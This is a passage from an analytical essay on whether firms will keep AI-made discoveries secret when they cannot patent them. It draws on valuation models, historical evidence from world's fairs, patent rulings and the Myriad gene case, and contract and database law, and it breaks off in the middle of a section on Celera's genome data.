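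Buckmaster suspected that more than a rumour had helped OpenAI. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, and he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on them. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It said it could not rule out, but thought it unlikely, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem, The Next Web reported. According to Research POP, OpenAI later said an investigation had confirmed that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. Buckmaster has not claimed to have proof that it did.

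A second dispute followed within weeks. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new system of enzymes in bacterial DNA sequences. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a scientist at the University of Copenhagen objected, because his or her team had been sharing its research with Claude and found that the announcement matched its own work. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and had not known of any earlier description of the same biology. Zhang also quotes the chief scientist of Resolution, an AI safety research group in Berkeley, who thinks such overlaps will keep happening even if AI systems never see private data, because published research already contains enough for them to find the answers.

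These cases weaken the argument that a rival with the same result has probably stolen it. The Navier–Stokes teams could both be innocent, since they built on the same published papers. But outsiders can't tell, so an honest rival may have trouble proving in court that its model found the result independently, and a thief can falsely claim that its model did.

If a rival always needed 88 hours to rediscover a result, λ would be about 100 a year and no secret would be worth keeping. That rate is far too high for most discoveries. OpenAI was working on one of the most famous questions in mathematics, with a precise statement and a computer to check the answer, and it set its agents to work on several other famous problems without announcing solutions to those. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computing at several million dollars, and Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium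 Prize Problem*, calculates that the tokens used across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Most firms would not spend that much on a hunch that a competitor had found something.

A rumour of a discovery makes it harder to keep secret, because rivals then know that there is something to find. Willison compares this with computer security, where the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that hearing of an unpublished flaw is now enough to find it, since people can set AI agents to search for it. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) makes the same observation. In 2022, Pelletier and a co-author found it reassuring that a product in public use at least shows competitors that a solution exists, but this is now a danger for the firm that holds the secret. The firm may have to hide that it has a discovery as well as the discovery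 itself, which is difficult if it wants to raise money, hire people or sell anything.

### When a secret becomes "readily ascertainable"

A firm loses trade secret protection once the information becomes readily ascertainable, even if no rival has found it. Most courts ask how much time, effort and expense it would take to work the information out, and they have assumed that a person would do the work. Sprankling thinks they will inevitably start to consider what an AI system could do. In one of his examples, a court held that a fireworks company's customer list, built through hundreds of hours of cold calls, was not readily ascertainable. An AI system might now compile the list quickly, and a similar system with the same prompt would presumably produce the same one. If so, a departing salesman could take the list to a competitor without breaching trade secret law, though he might still breach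 his contract. Sprankling cites an estimate that American businesses own about $5 trillion of secrets made by people, and some of these are at risk too.

A firm that used AI to develop a secret may have trouble proving that the secret is hard to duplicate. Plaintiffs in trade secret cases have usually shown that the secret was hard to develop and argued that it would be equally hard to duplicate. That argument fails if an AI system produced the secret in an afternoon. The firm can point out that its system is private, but it may still have to show that no public system would give the same answer to a similar prompt. A firm that used a public system could argue that nobody else would be likely to write the same long and complicated prompt. These are predictions, because nobody had yet sued over an AI-made trade secret when Sprankling wrote.

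The time, effort and expense test should protect expensive discoveries for now. A proof that required 10,000 agents and several million dollars is not readily ascertainable, even though it took less than four days. Later models cannot make a patented invention obvious, but a trade secret must still qualify as one when somebody takes it. A better model released in 2028 could therefore make a 2026 secret readily ascertainable and end its protection.

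### What a secret is worth compared with a patent

Suppose that a discovery earns a profit of π a year for as long as nobody else can use it, and nothing afterwards. Money that arrives later is worth less today, by a yearly discount rate r. A patent with a life of T years, and a probability q of surviving any challenge, is then worth

qπ(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

A secret has no fixed term. The chance that it survives to year t is e^(−λt), which reduces the value of later profits in the same way as discounting does. So the secret is worth

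π / (r + λ)

At a discount rate of 10%, a 20-year patent that is certain to survive is worth 8.65 years' profit. A secret that never ended would be worth 10, which is only a little more because profits more than 20 years away are worth little today. Setting the two formulas equal gives the annual rate of losing the secret at which the firm should be indifferent between secrecy and a patent. With a certain patent, the threshold is 1.6% a year, so secrecy is worth more only if the secret would last more than about 64 years on average. If the patent has a 50% chance of surviving, the threshold rises to 13% a year, or an average life of between seven and eight years.

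| Yearly rate of loss (λ) | Average life of the secret | Value of the secret, in years' profit | Chance of survival (q) at which a patent is worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 10.0 | No patent is worth as much |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 8.3 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 6.7 | 77% |
| 0.13 | 7.7 years | 4.3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 1.7 | 19% |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.48 | 6% |

When no person conceived the discovery, q is zero and secrecy always beats a patent. The lawyers' prediction rests on this comparison, which doesn't measure how much the secret is worth. If rivals need six months on average to match the discovery, the secret brings in less than half a year's profit. The firm might then do better to publish and take the credit, or might not make the discovery at all if the search is expensive.

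The formulas simplify by assuming that the yearly profit is constant and the same under a patent as under secrecy, that the patent starts at once and costs nothing, and that a patent which fails brings in nothing. The last assumption undervalues patents, because a doubtful patent can earn money for years before anyone challenges it, if anyone ever does. But the formulas also ignore what rivals learn from reading patents, which makes patents look more valuable than they are.

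They also assume that the profit stops as soon as one rival finds the secret. But a rival who finds it independently may prefer to keep quiet and share the market. In a textbook model of two firms that choose how much to produce, each then earns four-ninths of the monopoly profit. If the two firms lose the secret to everyone else at the same rate as the first firm lost it to the rival, the value of the six-month secret rises from 0.48 to about 0.68 years of monopoly profit, which is still small.

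A constant λ, the rate at which secrets are lost, is the assumption that fits recent experience least well. If AI systems keep improving, a secret that is hard to find this year will be easier to find next year. With a steady 5% rate of loss, a secret is worth 6.7 years' profit. If the rate starts at 5% and doubles every year, the secret is worth only about 2.7 years' profit. A firm that values its new secrets by how long its old ones lasted will therefore overvalue the new ones.

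### What happens when firms can disclose part of a discovery, or patent each other's

*Little Patents and Big Secrets* (2004), by James Anton and Dennis Yao, presents a richer model in which the innovator chooses how much to reveal. A firm has found a cheaper way to make something, and its rival does not know how much cheaper. Revealing some of the method, in a patent for example, shows that the firm is a strong competitor but also helps the rival copy it. When patents give only weak protection, the firm patents and reveals small improvements, which are not worth copying. It also reveals medium ones, which the rival copies and in effect pays for through the damages it expects to owe. The firm protects large ones mainly by secrecy and reveals only part of what it knows.

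Doubts about inventorship weaken patents on AI discoveries. If Anton and Yao are right, the discoveries kept secret will tend to be the most valuable ones, and the number of patents might barely change. But their argument depends on secrecy working. Rivals will spend the most to find large discoveries, so those may stay secret for less time.

*Secrecy versus Patenting* (2007), by Klaus Kultti, Tuomas Takalo and Juuso Toikka, reaches a different conclusion because it allows several firms to have the same idea. If a firm keeps the idea secret, a rival may patent it and shut the firm out, so the firm may patent even when secrecy would protect it better from copying. This reason to patent becomes stronger as rediscovery becomes more likely. In the simple formulas, the worst outcome for the holder of a secret is that its profit falls to zero, but here it may also have to stop using a factory it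 has already built. US law reduces this risk a little by giving a defence to anyone who was using a process commercially at least a year before the rival filed, but a firm that has only just started does not have this protection.

This argument can hold for AI-made discoveries too. A rival whose AI found the same result cannot validly patent it, but in practice the rival can name one of its scientists as the inventor and probably get the patent, since the Patent Office seldom asks how the invention was made. Or the rival's scientists may have conceived the idea themselves. So a firm that fears rediscovery but has no human inventor of its own has a reason to publish the result so that nobody else can patent it, which is called *defensive publication*. The firm gives up the secret but keeps the right to use the method. The prediction of widespread secrecy does not account for this option, which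 should matter most in crowded fields where many firms have similar models.

### The three test cases

For a theorem, q is zero, but π is usually close to zero as well, because hardly anyone makes money from being the only person to know a theorem. Mathematicians and AI laboratories gain credit instead, which goes to whoever publishes first, so a high risk of rediscovery makes them publish sooner. Buckmaster and Alpöge had meant to spend longer on their papers, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the rushed papers could "only be described as AI slop". Algorithms are different when a firm can use them privately. If a better way to plan routes saves a delivery company $10 million a year, the secret is worth about $17 million even if its average life is only two years, and no customer will see the algorithm. A few mathematical results, such as a weakness in a cipher, are valuable to their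 holder only while others do not know them.

The sums for a drug molecule are very different. Suppose the company files its patent early and testing takes ten years, leaving ten years of protection when sales begin. A certain patent is then worth 6.3 years' profit, counted from the launch. Without a patent, chemists can analyse the drug as soon as it is on sale. If rivals take two years on average to copy it and get approval, the head start is worth 1.7 years' profit. The company should therefore prefer a patent unless the patent's chance of surviving is below about 26%. Before settling for secrecy, it will try hard to find a person who conceived the molecule, or at least an improved version of it. If it finds nobody, it may abandon the molecule, because 1.7 years of profit will often not pay for a decade of trials. Secrecy still helps before the launch, while the company has not shown the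 molecule to anyone outside.

Training and production methods are the best candidates for secrecy because infringement of patents on them is hard to detect. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a court would uphold such a patent, but the holder would catch only one infringer in five. The effective q is then 16%, and the patent is worth 1.4 years' profit. Secrecy is worth more if the secret would last longer than about 19 months on average.

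A secret may not last that long at an AI laboratory. If five rivals are working on the same problem and each would take an average of five years to solve it, the first will succeed after one year on average. The secret is then worth 0.9 years' profit, less than even that weak patent. If there is no human inventor, the laboratory can't get a patent, and its best course is probably to use the method immediately and on as large a scale as it can, because others will soon know it. A manufacturer with a secret way of growing crystals could keep it for decades if it had few competitors and no rumours spread about its success.

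## What firms did where patents were missing or withdrawn

Firms have often had to do without patents, and many have chosen to. Switzerland had no full patent law until 1907, the Netherlands abolished its own in 1869, and the US Supreme Court narrowed patent protection for genes in 2013 and for software in 2014. None of these cases exactly matches that of a firm with an AI-made discovery, but they show what inventors did, whereas the lawyers' prediction rests on what a sensible firm would do.

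### Inventions at the world's fairs

Patent records are of little use for studying innovation without patents, because they omit unpatented inventions. The economic historian Petra Moser instead used the catalogues of world's fairs, where exhibitors showed new products whether or not they held a patent. The first fair, at London's Crystal Palace in 1851, had 17,062 exhibitors, and its committees turned away more than two-thirds of applicants.

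Moser (2007), in *Why Don't Inventors Patent?*, studied 7,219 British and American exhibits from four fairs held between 1851 and 1915. She identified British patents from the exhibition catalogue and American ones from patent records. In 1851, inventors had patented only 11% of the British exhibits and 15% of the American ones. The rate was not much higher among British prize winners, at about 16%. The cost of a patent explains little of this. A British patent could cost $37,000 in 2000 dollars and an American one $618, yet inventors in the two countries patented at similar rates and in the same industries.

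Whether inventors patented depended mostly on their industry. *Patents and Innovation in Economic History* (Moser, 2017) reports that in 1851 Americans had patented 44% of their manufacturing machines and none of their 32 chemical exhibits. The British figures were 30% and 5%. Anyone who bought a machine could take it apart, and in 1850 Isaac Singer needed only 11 days to work out how a competitor's sewing machine worked. Dyes were much harder to copy. European dyers tried for centuries to reproduce the bright madder red of the East, whose makers followed some 30 secret steps involving rancid oil, sheep dung and ox blood.

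Chemists then learned to analyse what they had been unable to copy. Dmitrii Mendeleev published the periodic table in 1869, two German chemists synthesised a key component of madder red the same year, and another chemist made artificial indigo about a decade later. American inventors had patented 5 of the 139 chemical exhibits (4%) at the 1876 fair, 12 of 63 (19%) at the 1893 fair and 17 of 90 (19%) at the 1915 fair. The patented share of manufacturing machines, which had always been easy to copy, stayed between 44% and 49%. Moser concluded that chemists turned to patents because secrecy had stopped working.

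The comparison with machines makes this persuasive, but the numbers are small and the chemical industry was changing in other ways. Companies' share of the American chemical exhibits rose from 15% in 1851 to 85% in 1915, and a company with lawyers may patent more readily than a lone inventor. The fairs also probably missed some secret inventions, since inventors with something to hide had reason to stay away. Others exhibited only the result, as when the Danish firm Drewsen & Sons showed its glazed paper but left the glazing machine at home.

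A larger difficulty is that an exhibit without a patent was not necessarily protected by secrecy. Its inventor may have thought a patent was not worth the fee, or may have relied on reputation and an early start. Moser's figures are strong evidence that most inventors did without patents, but only indirect evidence that they relied on secrecy.

### Countries without patent laws

Inventors in countries without patent laws could not choose between patenting and secrecy. *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser 2003) compares about 18,000 exhibits from northern Europe at the world's fairs of 1851 and 1876. Switzerland had no patent law in either year, Denmark had only rudimentary protection in 1851, and the Netherlands had abolished its law by 1876.

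Switzerland had no patents, yet it sent 110 exhibits per million people to the Crystal Palace exhibition, more than any country except Belgium, and won more than twice the average number of prizes per head. But countries without patents showed relatively few machines and more scientific instruments. Instruments, including watches, made up 27% of Swiss exhibits and 23% of Danish ones, compared with 8% of British ones. Secrecy protected instruments well because their quality depended on skills and materials that a buyer could not see.

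The Dutch case looks like an experiment because a free-trade party abolished the patent law for political reasons. Food processing, where secrecy also worked well, rose from 11% of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to 37% in 1876. Part of that rise had nothing to do with patents, since food also grew from about 4% of exhibits to nearly 16% in countries that kept their patent laws. At each fair, only two countries, both small, lacked patents, so a national peculiarity such as Swiss watchmaking could easily be mistaken for an effect of the law. Moser's finding about the direction of invention is plausible and fits her evidence on industries, but it is less secure than the large number of exhibits suggests.

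The absence of patents could help a firm and then hurt it, as it did the Dutch margarine maker Jurgens. According to Moser's *Patents and Innovation in Economic History*, the French chemist Mège Mouriès explained his process to two Dutch businessmen, Jurgens and van den Bergh, believing he had a patent. The Netherlands did not grant patents at the time, and the two began making margarine in 1871. After they quarrelled and separated, van den Bergh found a way to improve the taste and kept it secret. Jurgens did not manage to reverse-engineer it until 1905.

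If Moser is right that patent laws influence which problems inventors work on, a shift to secrecy may be hard to see in AI research. A firm that can't patent what its systems discover may point them at problems whose answers it can hide, such as a cheaper way to run a factory, and away from those whose answers it would have to sell openly, such as a new drug. Nobody would then find an unpatented drug that the firm had kept secret, because the firm would never have looked for one.

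American plant breeders before 1930 could protect new varieties with neither patents nor secrecy, since patent law excluded living things and anyone who bought a plant could grow more from a cutting. One nursery, Conard & Jones, spent two years introducing a Chinese rose to the United States, and within three years its competitors were selling their own plants of it. Another, Stark Brothers, built a cage with a burglar alarm to keep competitors from taking cuttings of its Golden Delicious apple. Congress responded in 1930 by creating patents for plants that could be reproduced from cuttings.

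These patents did less than the breeders had promised. Nearly half of those granted by 1970 were for roses, yet breeders registered fewer new roses after 1931 than before. Most of today's commercially successful roses descend from ones that public-sector scientists had bred earlier. Public research may also help in fields where firms can neither patent a discovery nor hide it, but somebody else has to pay for that research. A new rose takes up to 12 years to develop, and a drug takes about as long and costs far more.

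### What manufacturers told the surveys

Economists later surveyed firms about how well different methods protected their innovations. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues surveyed 650 senior research managers at US manufacturers, covering 130 lines of business, for *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987). The managers rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), separately for new products and new processes. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh ran a similar survey of 1,478 research laboratories in 1994, published in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), but asked for what share of each laboratory's innovations each method had been effective.

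| Method | Levin and colleagues, products (1–7) | Levin and colleagues, processes (1–7) | Cohen and colleagues, products | Cohen and colleagues, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| A head start | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |

Managers in both surveys rated secrecy above patents for protecting processes, as one would expect for methods that never leave the factory. For products, managers in the earlier survey rated patents above secrecy, while those in the later one rated secrecy well above patents. Firms may have become more secretive in between, but the surveys used different questions and samples, which could explain part of the change. Managers in the earlier survey thought a head start more effective than either patents or secrecy, so many firms that lose the chance of a patent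 lose something they weren't relying on.

Drugs were the main exception. Managers in that industry rated product patents 6.5 out of 7, and it was the only one of the 18 best-covered industries in which most managers rated product patents above every alternative. Levin and colleagues' explanation was that a court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical, but has much more trouble deciding whether two complicated machines do the same work in the same way.

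These are opinions on a scale without fixed points, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. Levin's sample also left out firms without publicly traded securities. This matters because a start-up, such as a small laboratory using AI to find molecules, may have no sales force or factory to rely on, and its patents may be the only thing it can sell.

Recent figures from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, fit the same pattern, although they don't separate products from processes. *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* covers companies that did or paid for research in 2022. About 45% called trade secrets very important, while 28% called ordinary patents very important and more than half called them not important. *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry* covers what companies had in 2021. Among manufacturers,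 8% had ordinary patents, 21% had trade secrets and 28% used non-disclosure or non-compete agreements. In food manufacturing, where the Dutch had once specialised, 3% had ordinary patents and 27% had trade secrets.

These figures do not measure how many inventions firms keep secret, because a trade secret here may be a customer list or a price. Better figures may be slow to arrive, because NCSES's *Annual Business Survey* (2026), released in August with data for 2023, had a shortened set of questions on technology and intellectual property.

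### Patents that governments and courts took away

The closest parallels to the human-inventor rule are cases in which firms lost the ability to patent something. An early case followed Prussia's annexation of several German territories in the 1860s. Prussian examiners demanded more novelty than the territories' own patent offices had, and Donges and Selgert (2021) found that new patents there fell sharply while the number of exhibits the territories sent to world's fairs rose. They attribute the rise to greater competition and a freer flow of knowledge. They may be right, but a firm could exhibit a product and still hide how it made it, so the exhibits can't show whether knowledge flowed more freely. The rise in exhibits does suggest that losing patents did not stop people from inventing.

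Patents on software and business methods became harder to get after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). Alice Corporation had patented a way of using a computer as a middleman, so that neither side of a financial trade had to trust the other to pay. The Court held that the underlying idea was abstract and that carrying it out on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. The ruling also cast doubt on thousands of existing software and business method patents.

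In *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (2022), Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues used machine learning to estimate which existing patents the ruling had put at risk, then compared companies by how much of their patent portfolio was exposed. Companies with more exposure applied for fewer patents afterwards. The large ones gained sales and market value and faced fewer lawsuits. The small ones faced more competition, and their profits and market values fell. The small ones also spent more on research and had more of their employees sign non-disclosure agreements.

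The agreements are the study's most direct measure of secrecy, and they became more common where patents had weakened, as the lawyers' prediction implies. They are still an indirect measure, because firms also use them to protect customer lists and business plans, and we can't tell from an employee's signature what the firm would otherwise have published. The fall in patenting is weaker evidence of secrecy, because firms stop applying for patents they expect the office to refuse. Each company's exposure is also an estimate.

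The difference between large and small companies is probably the most useful result. A large software company can profit from a method that everybody is free to use because it has customers, data and a sales force. It also gains when it can copy a small rival's method without being sued. Small companies had relied on patents to keep larger ones out, and secrecy only partly replaced that protection.

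Genes are the other modern case. Myriad Genetics, a company in Utah, held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes whose harmful variants greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that isolating a natural stretch of DNA does not make it patentable, although DNA altered in the laboratory can still be patented. Rival laboratories announced their own BRCA tests within a day.

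Those rivals could read the genes as well as Myriad could, but could not interpret them as well. Many patients have a rare variant, and the only way to learn whether it is dangerous is to compare many people who carry it, ideally with their relatives. Myriad had tested about a million people and had stopped adding its results to the public database in the mid-2000s. It said that only about 3% of its tests found a variant it could not classify, a much lower rate than other laboratories achieved.

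Myriad closed its database years before the ruling, when its patents were still in force and had about a decade left, although it is often cited as a firm that turned to secrecy when it lost its patents. The patents helped to create the secret. Because of them, nearly all American patients went to Myriad's laboratory, which collected data that nobody else could. Myriad kept that data secret after it lost the patents.

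Myriad had to tell each patient and doctor what it had concluded about that patient's variant, so clinics began collecting the reports and putting them, without names, in public databases. This slowly made some of Myriad's conclusions public, but it could not recover the family data behind them.

Similarly, a company whose AI system designed a drug molecule would have to reveal the molecule, but it could keep secret the results for the thousands of molecules that failed. Keeping them secret wouldn't stop a rival from copying the drug, but the results would help the company find its next drug sooner.

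### Stronger protection for secrets

If secrecy and patents are alternatives, better legal protection for secrets should draw firms away from patents. The economist Ivan Png tested this using differences between US state laws. From the 1980s onwards, most states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that replaced differing court decisions, but they did so in different years, and the Act changed the law much more in some states than in others. In *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), Png found that stronger protection for secrets was associated with less patenting. In *Law and Innovation* (2017), he found that companies spent more on research where the Act had strengthened protection, and that the effect was concentrated among larger companies and in high-technology industries.

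Png's results suggest that firms treat patents and secrecy as substitutes at the margin, and that a firm without patents still has a reason to invest if the law protects its secrets. They do not show how much firms would shift to secrecy if patents disappeared, because the Uniform Trade Secrets Act changed the law only moderately. States also chose when to adopt the Act. A state trying to attract technology companies may have passed it and offered tax breaks at about the same time, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate statistically.

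Large companies gained most here too. They have the lawyers to sue a departing engineer, and enough business of their own to use a secret without licensing it. A start-up that has to show its method to investors and partners benefits less.

### Firms that shared without patents

Some firms without patents published their improvements and built on one another's instead of keeping them secret. The economist Robert Allen called this collective invention in a 1983 article of that name. His example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, from about 1850 to 1875. Ironmasters told each other, in conversation and in papers to engineering societies, how they built their blast furnaces and how much fuel each one used. Firms made each new furnace a little taller than the last successful one, and its air blast a little hotter. Furnace height rose from about 50 feet to 80 feet or more,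 and blast temperature from about 600°F to 1,400°F, which saved a great deal of fuel.

Alessandro Nuvolari described a similar episode in Cornwall in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2004). Cornish tin and copper mines used steam engines to pump out water, and their coal was expensive because it came by sea. James Watt's patent on the separate condenser, which expired in 1800, had forced the mines to pay his firm heavy royalties and had stopped local engineers from making improvements that relied on it. In 1811 a group of mine managers began a monthly report, edited by one of them, Joel Lean, that listed each engine's design and how much water it raised per bushel of coal. By the 1840s the average engine did more than three times as much work per bushel. Cornish engineers took out few patents in these years, and Richard Trevithick did not patent the high-pressure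 engine he built in 1812, which others copied widely.

These firms had unusual reasons to share. A Cornish mine did not lose sales when its neighbour pumped more cheaply, since both sold their metal at a price set in a much larger market. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained from improvements in any of them. Engineers moved from one mine to another, and a good figure in Lean's report was good advertising for them. In Cleveland, many ironmasters owned land with iron ore in it, which became more valuable as local furnaces improved. Trying out a new furnace was expensive, so each firm learned more from its neighbours' results than from its own.

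This openness also had limits. Moser notes that the gains in Cleveland seem to have stayed very local. We can't tell from two well-documented cases how common sharing was, because historians study the places that left good records, and firms that share leave better records than firms that don't.

The cases suggest that firms share a method when they earn their money from something else and rivals' use of the method does them little harm. A company that sells computer chips, for instance, may publish a better way to train AI models because cheaper training helps its customers. A company whose income depends on having the best model has reason to keep it secret.

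### Was the Supreme Court right in *Kewanee*?

Chief Justice Burger's opinion in *Kewanee* sorted inventions into three groups: those the owner believes to be unpatentable, those that might be patentable, and those that clearly are. He saw little harm in letting firms keep unpatentable inventions secret, because no patent would have disclosed them anyway. For doubtful ones, he thought trade secret law usefully discouraged applications that deserved to fail. He worried only about clearly patentable inventions, but thought firms would hardly ever keep those secret.

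The surveys support Burger's view for drugs and, to some extent, for other chemicals. But research managers twice rated secrecy above patents for protecting manufacturing processes, and Harshaw's method of making crystals was such a process. The world's fairs are weak evidence against his view, because most of the prize-winning exhibits had no patent even though the juries had judged them novel and useful. Burger was right that patents give more legal rights than trade secrecy does, but the managers were also thinking about enforcement, which is hard when the copying happens inside a competitor's factory.

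Firms can patent part of what they know and keep the rest secret, though he also treated the choice as all or nothing. Myriad patented the genes and kept the data secret, and firms commonly patent a product while hiding the best way of making it. The duty to disclose the best way of carrying out a patented invention has had little force since 2011, when Congress decided that breaching it would no longer make a patent invalid.

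The human-inventor rule changes which of Burger's groups a discovery belongs to. A molecule that would be clearly patentable if a chemist conceived it is unpatentable if an AI system working alone did, and it falls into the doubtful group if the chemist's contribution is uncertain. So even if Burger was right that firms rarely hide clearly patentable inventions, by his own reasoning we should expect them to keep AI-made discoveries secret.

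### How far AI-made discoveries resemble these cases

The evidence most consistently shows that firms' choice of secrecy has depended more on how easily others could uncover the secret than on whether a patent was available. Chemists kept their methods secret even when they could have patented them, and Swiss inventors without patents turned to goods that were hard to copy. The same should hold for training and production methods, so the inventorship rules matter mainly for drug molecules.

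When the periodic table made it easier for chemists both to invent and to copy, inventors moved from secrecy to patents. AI now likewise helps firms discover things and helps rivals uncover those discoveries, but the holder of an AI-made discovery cannot turn to patents. If secrecy also fails, the firm can only rely on its head start or its existing customers and factories, or choose not to look for that kind of discovery.

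The human-inventor rule should lead to less secrecy than *Alice* did. *Alice* removed protection from a type of invention, and firms could not make an abstract idea patentable by changing how they worked. The human-inventor rule depends on how a discovery was made, so a firm may still get a patent by giving a chemist a real part in the work, or by claiming that a chemist had one. Software companies had no such option after 2014, so the rise in non-disclosure agreements among small ones probably overstates how much drug companies will turn to secrecy. It may be a better guide for algorithms, which *Alice* made hard to patent and which firms can run privately.

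The rule could also affect firms more unevenly than *Alice* did. Under *Alice*, if one company could not patent a method, its rivals generally could not either. But a firm that keeps an AI-made discovery secret may find that a competitor with a human inventor has patented the same thing. The Swiss and Dutch experience has no parallel to this, because inventors there did not have to fear anyone else's patent at home.

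The evidence on firm size applies more easily to AI discoveries. Large companies gained after *Alice* and did more research under stronger trade secret laws. The surveys found that head starts and sales forces, which large companies tend to have, protect products better than patents do. A small firm that uses an AI system to find molecules has few of these *complementary assets*, so without a patent it would depend on a contract to make a larger partner pay for what it finds.

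## Controlling a discovery by contract

A small firm with a valuable discovery and no patent needs either a customer it can trust or a way to sell the discovery without handing it over. For example, a laboratory's AI system might find a molecule that shrinks tumours. A drug company would sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the structure, which is the usual way round Arrow's disclosure paradox. The two sides would then negotiate a licence setting out what the company may use the molecule for (cancer but not arthritis, say), who else may see the data, and what the company will pay.

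American law lets two parties agree on royalties for something that nobody owns. In 1956 Jane Aronson, who had applied for a patent on a keyholder, licensed the design to the Quick Point Pencil Company for 5% of sales, or 2.5% if she had no patent within five years. She never got one, and competitors copied the keyholder. Quick Point paid the lower rate for 14 years, then asked a court to end its obligation. In *Aronson v. Quick Point Pencil* (1979) the Supreme Court ruled that the company had to keep paying. But Quick Point's competitors owed Aronson nothing, and a drug company that expects unlicensed copies soon after launch won't promise much.

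The holder of an algorithm can also keep it on its own server and sell the answers. A delivery company, for example, sends in its addresses and gets back a route. The company never receives the algorithm, so it can't leak it, and the holder can cut off a misbehaving customer without going to court. The terms of use usually forbid reverse engineering, resale and automated copying.

A visitor to a website has not necessarily agreed to its terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) explains that most US courts enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but not terms merely posted on the site. In 2024 a judge rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in. A firm that sells answers from a server should therefore require every customer to open an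 account and accept its terms.

### Selling facts that nobody owns

Two American cases about telephone directories show how much protection a contract can add. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the publisher Feist wanted to produce a directory covering a large part of Kansas. Rural, a local telephone company, refused to license its listings, so Feist copied them, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Supreme Court held that Feist had not infringed Rural's copyright. Facts cannot be copyrighted because they have no author, and Rural's alphabetical list of names, towns and numbers lacked even the small amount of creativity that copyright requires. The work Rural had put into collecting the listings did not entitle it to copyright protection.

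ProCD later spent more than $10 million combining over 3,000 directories into a database, which it sold on disc. It charged businesses more than consumers, and a licence in the box limited the cheaper version to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and sold access to the listings online. After *Feist* he could expect to win on copyright, but in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that copyright is a right against the whole world, whereas a contract affects only the people who agree to it. He noted that the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street.

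Under *ProCD*, the holder of an AI-made discovery can sell it under a contract that restricts how customers use it, even if anyone else may freely copy it. But if one customer posts it online, the holder usually has no claim against strangers who download it.

### When copyright law overrides the contract

Not all courts follow *ProCD*. The Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, any right under state law that is equivalent to copyright, and contracts are a matter of state law. Easterbrook thought the rights created by an ordinary contract were never equivalent, because a contract requires an agreement and copyright does not.

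The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was in effect an attempt to control copying, which only copyright law may do. In 2024 Judge Alsup, in California, ruled similarly against the social media company X, which had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling its users' posts. He thought X was trying to build a private copyright system through terms it imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

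A more recent ruling in California reached the opposite conclusion. Reddit had sued Anthropic for using Reddit's content to train AI models. In March 2026 a federal judge held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claims, including breach of contract, and sent the case back to state court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) attributes the result largely to Reddit's user agreement and its technical barriers to copying. The same reasoning would make Anthropic's own terms easier to enforce.

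These disputes matter less to the laboratory with the molecule. Alsup said he was not concerned with contracts that sophisticated parties negotiate at arm's length, and a promise not to manufacture a chemical has little to do with copying a text. The risk is greatest for a firm that sells data or written results to the public on standard terms.

### Europe's database right

The European Union's 1996 Database Directive instead creates a property right. Anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others, including people who never signed a contract, from extracting a substantial part of it for 15 years. The maker does not have to show any human creativity.

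In 2004 the European Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data does not count towards this right. The case concerned the British Horseracing Board's lists of runners, which the board drew up. A company that collects known protein structures could probably claim the right, but one whose AI system generates new structures would have trouble, because most of its money went on creating the data.

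It is also unclear whether the EU's database right has achieved much. The European Commission's first evaluation, in 2005, found no proven effect on the production of databases. A leading international directory listed 3,092 databases from the EU in 1998, when the first member states had put the right into national law, and 3,095 in 2004. Publishers still told the Commission that they depended on the right, and the EU kept it. A second evaluation in 2018 again found no proven effect. Counts of databases are a crude measure, since they ignore size and quality, and nobody knows how many Europe would have had without the right. Still, the American database industry managed after *Feist* with contracts and technical barriers.

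European law can also give the owner of an unprotected database more control over its users than the owner of a protected one has. The Directive gives lawful users of a protected database certain freedoms that no contract can remove. In a 2015 case brought by Ryanair, the Court of Justice held that these rules do not cover unprotected databases, so their owners may restrict customers by contract as far as national law allows.

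### Celera's genes

The best evidence on how this kind of contract affects later research comes from the race to sequence the human genome. From 1996, laboratories in the public Human Genome Project had to post each stretch of DNA online within 24 hours of sequencing it. Celera, a private company, started sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001, when it published an incomplete draft. The public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft by 2003, so for up to two years Celera controlled some genes that nobody else had sequenced.

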